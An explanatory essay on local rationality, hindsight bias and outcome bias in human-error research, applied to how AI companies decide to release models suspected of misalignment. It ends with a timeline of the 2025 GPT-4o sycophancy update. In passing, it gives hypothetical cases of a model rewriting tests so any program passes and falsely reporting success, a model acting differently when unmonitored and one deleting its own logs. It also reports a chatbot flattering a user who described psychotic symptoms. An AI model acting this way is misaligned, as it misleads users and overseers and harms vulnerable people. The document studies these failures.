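# Local rationality and the new view of human error applied to decisions to release AI models

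## What do "local rationality" and the "new view" of human error mean?

Local rationality is the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and in organizations, and is the central idea in what researchers in that field call the new view of human error. After an accident, investigators who take this view try to find out why a decision that now looks reckless seemed reasonable to the people who made it. Psychologists, engineers and physicians developed the approach by studying accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. A similar problem now arises in companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), whose executives may have to decide whether to release a model when tests have given them some reason to suspect that it pursues unintended goals.

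### The old view and the new view

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts two views of human error in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002). The old view holds that human error causes most accidents. It treats the engineered system as basically safe and the unreliable people in it as the main threat, so a company gets safer by selecting and training its staff better, writing more procedures, automating, and disciplining people who make mistakes. An investigation can then end by concluding that human error was the cause. In the new view, human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system and the starting point for an investigation. Dekker argues that no system is safe by itself, because the people in it have to pursue several conflicting goals at once, and any safety comes from how they manage those conflicts.

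The old view is still common. In *State of science*, a review of about sixty years of error research, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) report that people in safety-critical industries routinely attribute 50 to 90 percent of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. Managers and regulators use such figures to justify replacing people with automation or punishing them for breaking rules. The review describes the debate over the whole concept of human error as unresolved after more than thirty years.

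In 1796, as Woods and Cook recount in *Perspectives on Human Error*, the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. Maskelyne blamed Kinnebrook's ability or effort. Another astronomer, Bessel, later compared observers and found wide differences among them. The task required an observer to listen to a pendulum clock while watching an object cross a hairline in the telescope, and people combine sound and sight differently. Firing Kinnebrook did not make the task easier. Astronomers made progress when they redesigned the instruments and the method.

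The other case is from military aviation. In 1947 investigators were putting crashes down to pilot error, on the grounds that the aircraft could fly, other pilots flew it successfully, and the instruments had displayed what the pilot needed to know. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones instead studied 460 errors in operating cockpit controls, using interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Pilots confused the flap handle with the landing-gear handle because the two sat together and looked and felt the same, as Dekker explains in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*. They also mixed up the throttle, mixture and propeller controls because the positions changed from one cockpit to another. Fitts and Jones wrote that practically all pilots made such errors at times, "regardless of experience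 or skill". A few years earlier the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis had found the same confusion of flaps and gear in the B-17 bomber and had fixed a small rubber wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever. Read and colleagues write that this line of work made the errors virtually disappear.

Chapanis's remedy is stronger evidence for the new view than the diagnosis is, because the error went away when he changed the levers and left the pilots as they were. The 460 cases came from pilots' own accounts, so they are better evidence of which mistakes a cockpit makes likely than of how often pilots make them. Woods and Cook accept this limit for error research in general. They say researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, but are very weak at predicting when, or how many.

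Both cases, though, concern slips in perception or movement. Kinnebrook did not choose to misjudge a star, and no pilot decided to pull up the wheels while landing. To extend the new view to deliberate choices, which people make after discussion and with the warnings available to them, researchers needed a theory of how people decide.

### From bounded rationality to local rationality

The idea of local rationality comes partly from economics. Classical economic theory assumes a decision-maker who has complete information about the options, foresees what each would lead to, and can calculate which is best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing power that living beings actually have. Two years later he named the idea bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's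 *Bounded Rationality* includes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows why the classical standard is too demanding. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize, whereas a sensible person would guess.

The other half came from the computer scientist Allen Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1981). Newell's agent has a body that can act, a store of knowledge and a set of goals. A single law governs its behavior: if the agent knows that one of its actions will bring about one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell points out that nothing in this law refers to the best action. If the actions in set A₁ achieve one goal and those in set A₂ achieve another, an agent with both goals will choose from the overlap, A₁ ∩ A₂. If the overlap is empty, the law doesn't determine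 what the agent will do. Newell therefore adds preferences between goals, but concedes that some situations remain undetermined.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) starts from Newell's idea that people use what they know to pursue their goals, then adds the limits they work under. People notice only some of the data, know only some of what matters, call to mind only part of what they know, and may have conflicting goals. Within those limits their behavior is "rational, though possibly erroneous", which the book calls "local" rationality. The book concludes that it makes little sense to judge a decision afterward against an ideal procedure that would need unlimited time and attention. It is more useful to compare what the situation demanded with what the people in it had available to meet the demand.

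In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker tells investigators to assume that people did reasonable things given their knowledge, objectives, point of view and limited resources, and to reconstruct those conditions until the action makes sense. Regulators have also adopted this approach. *Local Rationality*, a page on safety culture from Canada's National Energy Board, adds social norms and experience to the factors that shape a person's understanding of a situation.

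Dekker makes two different claims for the local rationality principle. In the 2002 article he calls it one of the most important empirical regularities in human factors since the mid-1940s. He also writes that what people do has to make sense to them, "otherwise they would not do it". If this has to be true, no accident could count against it, and the principle is a rule of method, that investigators should keep looking until they can make sense of the action. The narrower empirical finding is that errors are associated with features of people's tools, tasks and pressures, and that changing those features changes the errors.

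### Knowledge, mindset and goals

Woods and Cook sort the influences on an intention to act into knowledge, mindset (what a person is attending to and how they picture the situation) and goals. These work together, as when a woman is driving to collect her son from school and the tire-pressure light comes on. She knows the light often comes on in cold weather, and it is a cold day. She is late and the traffic is heavy. She drives on, and ten minutes later the tire bursts.

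Her knowledge was true in general but wrong about this tire. Woods and Cook would call it an oversimplification, a shortcut that usually works but whose limits the person does not know or does not think of. Knowledge can also be simply wrong, or it can be inert, meaning that a person learned something in one setting and fails to recall it in another where it matters. For example, the driver may once have read that a car with a soft tire pulls to one side, but not think of it in heavy traffic when she feels the steering tug at her hands.

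Mindset misleads people mostly when they hold on to it too long. Once she has settled on the cold as the explanation, she attributes the tug to a crosswind. Woods and Cook call this fixation. The person's first assessment is usually reasonable given the early evidence, but they do not revise it when they have the chance, and they discount or reinterpret whatever does not fit. Fixation is especially likely when strong early signs point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker, later signs point to the right one. Studies of how people recover from such errors have found that it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view.

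She had two goals, to be on time and to be safe. In Newell's terms, her belief about the cold put "drive on" in the overlap, among the actions that seemed to serve both goals, so she felt no dilemma. In other cases people feel the conflict strongly. Woods and Cook describe an anesthesiologist who notices a hint of a problem in a patient's history. Further tests would cost money, delay the operation and annoy the surgeons, and might well reveal nothing. Some doctors order the tests and others don't, and hospitals seldom discuss openly which they want. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998) observes that outsiders emphasize production while things go well and protection against failure after an accident, but that the people doing the work have to manage both all the time, and every action they take is a gamble.

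After the tire bursts, the light seems like the only thing that mattered. Much of that impression comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once you know it.

### The sharp end and the blunt end

Unlike the driver, who set her own goals, people at work often have goals set by others. Human-factors researchers describe this by distinguishing a "sharp end" from a "blunt end", an idea Woods and Cook credit to the psychologist James Reason. The sharp end is the people who work directly with the hazardous process, such as pilots, nurses or the testers of an AI model. The blunt end is the managers, regulators and suppliers who set the resources, rules and pressures under which those people work.

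Woods and Cook illustrate the relation with the crash of an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Ontario. The flight could not carry both all the waiting passengers and enough fuel to reach its destination. The captain decided to leave passengers behind, but the company overruled him and had the plane take less fuel and refuel at Dryden, where freezing rain began to fall. Under safety rules, the crew could not de-ice the wings with an engine running. They could not shut down the engines either, because the plane's auxiliary power unit was out of order and the airport had no equipment to restart them. Canceling the takeoff would have stranded a full plane, cost the carrier money and exposed the captain to possible sanctions. He tried to take off with ice on the wings, and the plane crashed.

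People first thought a reckless pilot had ignored obvious threats. In a four-volume report, the official investigators described the background to his decision. The carrier was new to jets and had invested too little in running them, its parent company had kept its distance from safety matters, and the regulator was short of staff and money. Taking off was still the wrong decision, but other people had been narrowing the captain's options long before he made it.

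This way of explaining accidents moves attention from the sharp end to the blunt end, and it is not obvious where that shift should stop. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable about this problem. An operator types the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" refuse to blame him and point to the managers and designers instead. The managers and designers protest that they did not know what the consequences would be, that they all have deadlines and budgets, and that their accusers have the benefit of hindsight. The enlightened people do not know what to answer. Executives also work under pressure from investors, competitors and governments, and critics of the new view press its supporters on whether the local rationality principle covers executives as fully as it covers pilots.

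### What local rationality leaves open

Calling a decision locally rational describes how someone reached it. The decision may still be wrong, as the driver was about her tire, and it may not meet any outside standard. Woods and Cook say explicitly that "rational" here has nothing to do with conforming to policies, procedures or formal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates theories of how people decide from standards for evaluating what they decide, and illustrates the difference with arithmetic. A psychologist may be able to explain why a child writes that 7 times 8 is 54, but the correct answer is still 56.

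The principle also does not limit what a person's goals may be. A burglar who picks the house with the open window is locally rational. When Dekker adds that people do not come to work to do a bad job, he is also assuming good faith. That assumption is safe enough for most pilots and nurses, but an investigator would have to check it in any particular case.

Whether people are responsible for an error is a separate question from whether their conduct made sense to them. Dekker is hostile to punishment, and in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure* he objects to the prosecution of maintenance workers after the crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people. The workers had put oxygen generators on the aircraft without the protective shipping caps, and the generators caught fire. Dekker's first reason is that fear of prosecution stops people from reporting problems, and his second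 is that the Miami workshop had no caps, so the workers could not have fitted them. Neither reason is simply that the workers' conduct made sense to them. A mechanic who had caps within reach but left them off to get home early would also have done what made sense to him, and few people would excuse him.

### How an AI company decides to release a model

A release decision is a company's choice to make a model available to outside users, usually after a series of tests. Staff measure how well the model does useful work, whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and how it behaves when it has an opportunity to cheat, deceive or go beyond its instructions. Companies may also let outside evaluators, from government institutes or independent research groups, examine the model before release. Evaluators who didn't build the model can bring a fresh view to a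 team fixed on its first explanation, provided they get enough time and access.

Internal reviewers then compare the results with the limits the company has set for itself and advise the chief executive or a small group of senior people, who decide. They can hold the model back and train it further, offer it only to selected customers, or release it to everyone with filters that block some requests and monitoring of what it does. The company normally publishes the model with a system card that reports its tests, known faults and safeguards. Because the company writes the card, it is good evidence of what staff admitted to knowing at the time, but weaker evidence of everything they knew.

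An AI model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend and would not approve of. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests. The model cannot find the fault, so it rewrites the tests until any program would pass them, then tells the user that the program works. Trying and failing to repair the program would only have been incompetence, but the model used a method the user would have rejected and hid that it had done so.

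Testers who see this happen a few times can't yet tell whether the instructions were ambiguous, the behavior occurs only under the artificial conditions of the test, or the model does it regularly wherever nobody checks. A suspected-misaligned model is one for which the developer has real but inconclusive evidence of this kind. As with the driver's dashboard light, there is often a harmless explanation available. The testers who read the records of what the model did are at the sharp end, while the executives who decide on its release are at the blunt end and may see only a summary.

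## How does knowing the outcome change how people judge a decision?

People who know how a decision turned out judge it differently from people who don't, and psychologists have measured two separate effects. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, as with the driver's warning light after her tire burst. Outcome bias makes people judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. Suppose a company releases an AI model that does serious harm. A director who now says that anyone could have seen it coming may be showing hindsight bias. A director who accepts that the risk looked small at the time but thinks worse of the decision anyway is showing outcome bias. Both effects make the local rationality principle harder to apply, because an investigator has to work out what made sense to people who did not know the outcome.

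### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on this question. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes three of them, all with students at Israeli universities. In the basic design, each student read a short passage about an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One passage was about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and the possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence that gave one of the four outcomes as the true one. Fischhoff assigned these sentences at random, so most of the students who got one read a false ending.

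Students who read a passage about fighting between the British and the Gurkhas, with no ending, gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those who also read that the British had won gave it 57 percent, although they were asked only what the passage made likely. The estimate for a Gurkha victory likewise rose from 21 to 38 percent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

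The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students in one group rated this fact 5.8 if they had read that the British won and 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won.

People can learn from outcomes. In Fischhoff's example, a judge has seen four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge may properly raise the estimate above 50 percent. Fischhoff also concedes that nobody can say what the correct probability was for a single war, so the students' higher estimates alone do not show that they were wrong.

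The other two experiments avoid this problem because their questions have a right answer. Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still put its probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not known it. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, which is close to what an investigator has to do. Those who had read an ending put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8, so trying to ignore the ending hardly helped.

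Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. After a disaster, a tester may likewise sincerely but wrongly remember having been sure that a model was dangerous, so what the tester wrote before the release is better evidence of what they thought at the time.

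Fischhoff's explanation is that people immediately fit the outcome into what they already know, without noticing, and then cannot undo this. Working backward from the outcome also hides the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides where someone starting at the entrance might get lost.

### Signals and noise

Fischhoff took the idea partly from a history book, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). In a later introduction titled *Hindsight bias*, he writes that it strongly influenced his dissertation. Wohlstetter showed how people came to blame the navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the Japanese attack. A signal here is evidence that points to what is going to happen, and noise is all the other evidence. Fischhoff quotes her: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal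 clear." Beforehand it has several possible meanings.

In an invented example, an AI company makes 100 releases. Testers raise vague concerns before 30 of them, for instance that the model sometimes behaves oddly when it detects no monitoring. Three releases turn out badly, and all three were among those 30.

| | Turned out badly | Turned out fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers raised concerns | 3 | 27 | 30 |
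| Testers raised no concerns | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Investigators start with the three disasters and find that before each one, a tester voiced concern in a memo and the executives went ahead anyway. Because all three bad releases carried a warning, the warning looks decisive. But the executives had a memo and no disaster, so they had to ask how often a release with a warning turns out badly. Of the 30 releases that carried a warning, 3, or 10 percent, did. Investigators tend not to see the other 27 memos, since nobody investigates releases that went well.

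The memos were still informative. The risk was 3 percent across all 100 releases, but 10 percent for releases with a memo and zero for those without one. An executive who said afterward that the testers' concerns were noise would also be wrong.

A 10 percent chance of a bad release may still be far too high. Suppose that holding back a flagged model for more tests costs 20 million dollars and that the tests would find any serious fault. If a bad release does a billion dollars' worth of harm, the expected harm of releasing a flagged model is 100 million dollars, five times the cost of waiting. The company should then hold back all 30 flagged models, even though the delay will prove unnecessary for 27 of them. If a bad release does only 100 million dollars' worth of harm, the expected harm is 10 million, and releasing is defensible even though three releases will go wrong. Correcting for hindsight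 lowers the probability from near certainty to 10 percent, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should have accepted that risk. Few people would accept it where the possible harm includes many deaths.

The example also doesn't distinguish between kinds of memo. In practice, one tester may write that something feels off, while another attaches a record of the model deleting its own logs. Investigators would want to know which kind the executives had, and how hard it would have been for them to find out more.

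### Outcome bias

People show outcome bias even when they know the correct probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling people the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

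Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of thinking behind this decision and others like it, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The same students rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the gap smaller.

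Because a physician could have known more than the description included, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the odds. A man could take 200 dollars or an 80 percent chance of 300 dollars. When he took the gamble, students rated his decision 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure 200 dollars instead, students thought better of his choice if they learned that the gamble would have lost.

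Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether outcomes ought to affect their ratings of decisions. One was unsure and seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight said the outcome had not influenced them, but the ratings of all four showed that it had.

Outcomes also affect how professional reviewers judge a decision. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed and wrote a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, according to their own idea of reasonable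 practice. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The pattern appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs.

This study is closer to an accident inquiry than the student experiments are, because the reviewers were experts in the work they judged. All of the patients were harmed, and the degree of harm alone changed the experts' verdict on the same care, which shows that outcomes can affect judgment even when all of them are bad.

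### One precaution, before and after a flood

Courts ask people to judge whether someone took reasonable care, usually after an accident. Under a well-known rule from the American judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an injury and L is the size of the loss. P is the probability before the accident.

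Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can judge how likely an accident looked before it happened. They played 76 Stanford students a slide show with sound about a city that has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when no boats use the river. An operator would cost 100,000 dollars a year. If ice and debris jammed under the lowered bridge, they could cause a flood, which would cost a million dollars. Hiring the operator pays if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent.

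One group of students acted as a planning committee that had to decide in advance whether to hire the operator, and only 6 of the 25 (24 percent) chose to do so. The other students acted as jurors in a lawsuit. They heard nearly the same testimony, but also learned that the city had not hired an operator and that a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter and flooded a bakery. Of the 51 jurors, 29 (57 percent) found the city liable for negligence, though it had made the same choice as three quarters of the planners.

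The students' probability estimates help explain how the verdicts could move so far. Many students put the probability at 5 percent or 15 percent, just on either side of the 10 percent cutoff, so a modest shift in the estimate was enough to turn a verdict for the city into one against it. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some students may instead have decided first that the city was to blame and then picked a number above 10 percent to match.

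The experiment had other weaknesses. The students decided alone, without the deliberation of a real jury, and received no instructions on the burden of proof. A trial may also be a different task from a planning meeting, since it draws attention to blame. But the jurors gave higher probabilities as well as harsher verdicts, which suggests that the setting doesn't fully explain the difference.

### How large the effects are

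Researchers usually report such effects as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. With a gap of that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac-style general-knowledge questions. In *The hindsight bias*, an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, and called the effect small.

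Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending with 890 participants and found a d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. Their pooled d across all comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists another failure, but it appears to come from the same Brazilian project. The bias is well supported overall, but its strength varies a good deal, so some judges may not show it strongly.

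Outcome bias has held up better in its main replication. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, an effect size (d) of 1.10. When the patient had made the decision, d was 0.77. Both effects are large by psychology's standards, although they come from a single medical story.

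Most of Baron and Hershey's students thought outcomes should not count, but most people in this retest's larger sample thought they should, giving an average above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 participants leaned the other way, and even they rated successful decisions higher (d = 0.64). Many people who let an outcome affect their judgment are therefore following a principle they accept. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" when they discuss whether results can properly add to blame. But participants were asked to rate the quality of thinking, and the principle is hard to defend for that purpose when judges know all the odds.

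### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight does little to change their judgments. In the flood experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, the judge told about half of the jurors that hindsight vision is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which events could have gone differently. The city's lawyer made a similar appeal to them. Of these jurors, 56.0 percent found the city liable, compared with 57.7 percent of those who were not warned.

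Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier attempts to reduce hindsight bias, which were similarly disappointing. Telling people to try harder, making the task matter to them personally and rewarding unbiased answers all failed. The methods that helped a little made people do something, such as state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred or list facts that supported various outcomes. The flood jurors were only advised to imagine alternatives, and they may not have done so. Still, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

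Aiyer and colleagues describe experiments by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when they had to attend to the intentions behind a decision before evaluating it. The new view asks investigators to work in roughly this order, reconstructing the reasoning before they assess it. This may help, but investigators usually know the result while they reconstruct the reasoning, and Fischhoff's students could not set that kind of knowledge aside when they tried.

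### Near-misses

Luck can also make a risky decision look sound. A near-miss is an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. For example, a newly released AI model deletes a customer's records, but the customer happens to have copied them the night before. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near-miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

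Dillon and Tinsley also found that participants who knew of earlier near-misses chose riskier options than participants who did not. They concluded that people felt safer after a near-miss, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. They considered and rejected the explanation that participants were learning from each escape, which is some evidence that the danger is smaller than it seemed. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur.

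Harmless outcomes among the 100 releases can be weak evidence that the testers' concerns were unfounded. If each flagged release has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of five in a row without harm is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. An executive who has overruled the testers five times without consequences has therefore learned little about whether they were right, but will probably feel that their concerns are exaggerated. Others in the company will think the same and take the testers' sixth memo less seriously than their first.

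Most risky releases turn out fine, so outcome bias usually favors the executives who approve them. Suppose a company releases 30 flagged models, each with a 10 percent risk of disaster, and three of the releases end in disaster. If releasing a model at that risk was a bad decision, the company made 30 bad decisions. Someone who judges only the disasters will be too harsh on those three decisions relative to the other 27, and too lenient on the rest. Fairness could mean blaming the executives for all 30.

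### From laboratory judges to judges of executives

Unlike outsiders judging a company, the people in these experiments knew everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that outside the laboratory an outcome can be fair evidence. After a patient dies, someone who does not know what risk the doctor saw has some reason to suspect that it was high, and more reason if the doctor has a motive to mislead. After an AI model does harm, outsiders know less than the executives do about the test results, and the company has lawsuits to fear. Outsiders are then right to be more suspicious because of the harm and to press for internal records. If those records show fully what the executives knew, the harm is no further evidence about the quality of the decision, and giving it extra weight would be outcome bias.

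None of the experiments used AI executives or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The nearest evidence comes from the studies of anesthesiologists and NASA staff, and from a study of punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. In that last study, *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed citizens eligible for jury service a videotaped summary of an environmental damage lawsuit and found hindsight effects on their judgments too. It is hard to say whether a catastrophe would produce a stronger bias. Fischhoff found that surprising outcomes shifted people's estimates of the odds most, which suggests it would, but the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found weaker effects for real events than for quiz questions.

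Release decisions also lack the precise probabilities given in laboratory experiments. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey replaced the 8 percent death rate with two conflicting hospital studies, one putting it at 4 percent and the other at 12. The gap between ratings of decisions that turned out well and those that turned out badly stayed about the same. But experts can disagree far more widely about the risk from a model suspected of being misaligned, and a wider range makes it easier for someone judging the decision to choose a figure that fits the outcome.

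The judgment people made beforehand may also have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the likelihood of whatever has not happened yet. We can't tell from the difference between the planners and the jurors which group was nearer the truth. An executive who has never seen a model cause a disaster may have been too optimistic, and the critics may now be too severe. About a quarter of the planners would have paid for the bridge operator without being told of a flood, so a person could criticize the city's decision without hindsight.

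Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the operation. Participants were more inclined to say yes when the patient had lived than when he had died, although the difference was small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Organizations that want to assign blame fairly often use a similar question, called a substitution test, which asks whether a comparable, competent person in the same position would have done the same thing. If knowing the outcome affects answers to this test too, people who know about a disaster are poorly placed to apply it to the executives who approved the release. It would then be better to ask competent people who have seen the same evidence as the executives and do not know how the release turned out.

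## How do investigators reconstruct why a decision made sense at the time?

Investigators cannot simply ignore the outcome, so a written procedure for recording what people could see and what they wanted can help them. Dekker's 2002 article on accidents describes three errors that investigators make when they work backward from an accident, then sets out a five-step procedure. His examples come mostly from aviation, but the method also fits OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company began withdrawing within days, because the company and its employees have described how the decision came about.

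### Errors that come from working backward

Dekker's main example is American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The plane was almost two hours late. Near Cali the controller offered a different runway, and the captain and first officer accepted it in four seconds. Shortly before the crash the plane turned left, toward the mountains, and the crew did not notice.

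One error is to pick out the evidence that fits the outcome. The official investigators saw haste behind the Cali crew's mistakes. They quoted the captain asking the first officer to keep the speed up, and the first officer saying ten minutes later that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators took such remarks from more than half an hour of flight and left out what happened in between, when the crew's view of the situation may have changed. Investigators who have already settled on haste will look for signs of it and find them. Haste may still have played a part. The captain apparently wanted to save time so that the flight attendants would get their required rest, and Dekker's own method asks investigators to identify such goals. But they need evidence that a goal was affecting people when they made the choice, and remarks from other moments are weak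 evidence of that.

Investigators also try to explain what people did by saying what they could have done instead. After a crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, American investigators wrote that the plane could have survived a sudden wind shift if the crew had held its nose 15 degrees up, set a certain engine thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that statements like this may help prevent future accidents, but they don't explain why the crew did something else. They also make the flight look like a series of choices that the crew kept getting wrong. People in the middle of a task often don't feel that they face a choice, because nothing they have noticed gives them a reason to stop.

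The third error is to compare what people did with rules or data that nobody was looking at. Boeing listed the displays that would have shown the Cali crew that they were turning, such as the bank angle and the moving heading indicators. Dekker replies that data can be available in a cockpit without being observable to a crew who are busy with something else. Similarly, investigators can nearly always find a written procedure that people did not follow. But people also depart from procedures on days when nothing goes wrong, so a broken rule explains little until investigators know how often people break it safely.

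### Dekker's five steps

1. **Lay out the sequence of events in the language of the work.** Investigators list what people noticed, said and did, and what changed around them, in order of time. They use the terms that pilots or engineers use and avoid psychological ones. Even "decision making" covers too much behavior to be useful at this stage.
2. **Divide the sequence into episodes, if necessary.** Every event has earlier causes, so no accident has a true beginning. Investigators should choose a starting point and explain the choice.
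3. **Find out how the world looked or changed during each episode.** Investigators establish what the process was doing and what data people had, then set this beside what people did.
4. **Identify people's goals, focus of attention and knowledge at the time.** Many of the goals that people pursue at work appear in no document. How the organization reacted to earlier cases is a good clue to which goal usually wins when two conflict.
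5. **Step up to a conceptual description.** Investigators retell the events in the terms of psychology or human factors, and link each concept to evidence from the first step.

Dekker complains that investigators jump straight to the last step. They find that a pilot misjudged how fast another aircraft was approaching and write "loss of situation awareness", so nobody can check the inference. Working through the steps in between leaves a trail that other people can follow and dispute. Even then, he writes, the result remains "a fictional story, an approximation", open to revision when new evidence appears. He supports the method with examples but does not test it, so his article offers no evidence that two teams using it would agree or that it reduces hindsight bias.

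### Laying out the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, the chatbot answered that it was proud of them for speaking so clearly.

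Two sources describe the decision in detail. OpenAI published its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Seven months later, the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The following sequence combines both accounts.

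| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders receive emails from users about strange, intense conversations with ChatGPT. Late in the month OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG. |
| April | Engineers build many candidate updates and keep the handful that score best on intelligence and safety tests. In trials with some users, a version known as HH does best. |
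| April | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tries HH and says that it feels off. |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases HH to all users. |
| April 26–27 | Users complain about flattery. Late on Sunday, staff edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
| April 28 | OpenAI starts to restore an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours. |

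The sequence divides easily into training, testing, the release decision and the weekend that followed, but investigators will find it harder to decide where it should begin and end. They will study the testers' warning if they start with the release decision, or why the model became sycophantic if they start with training.

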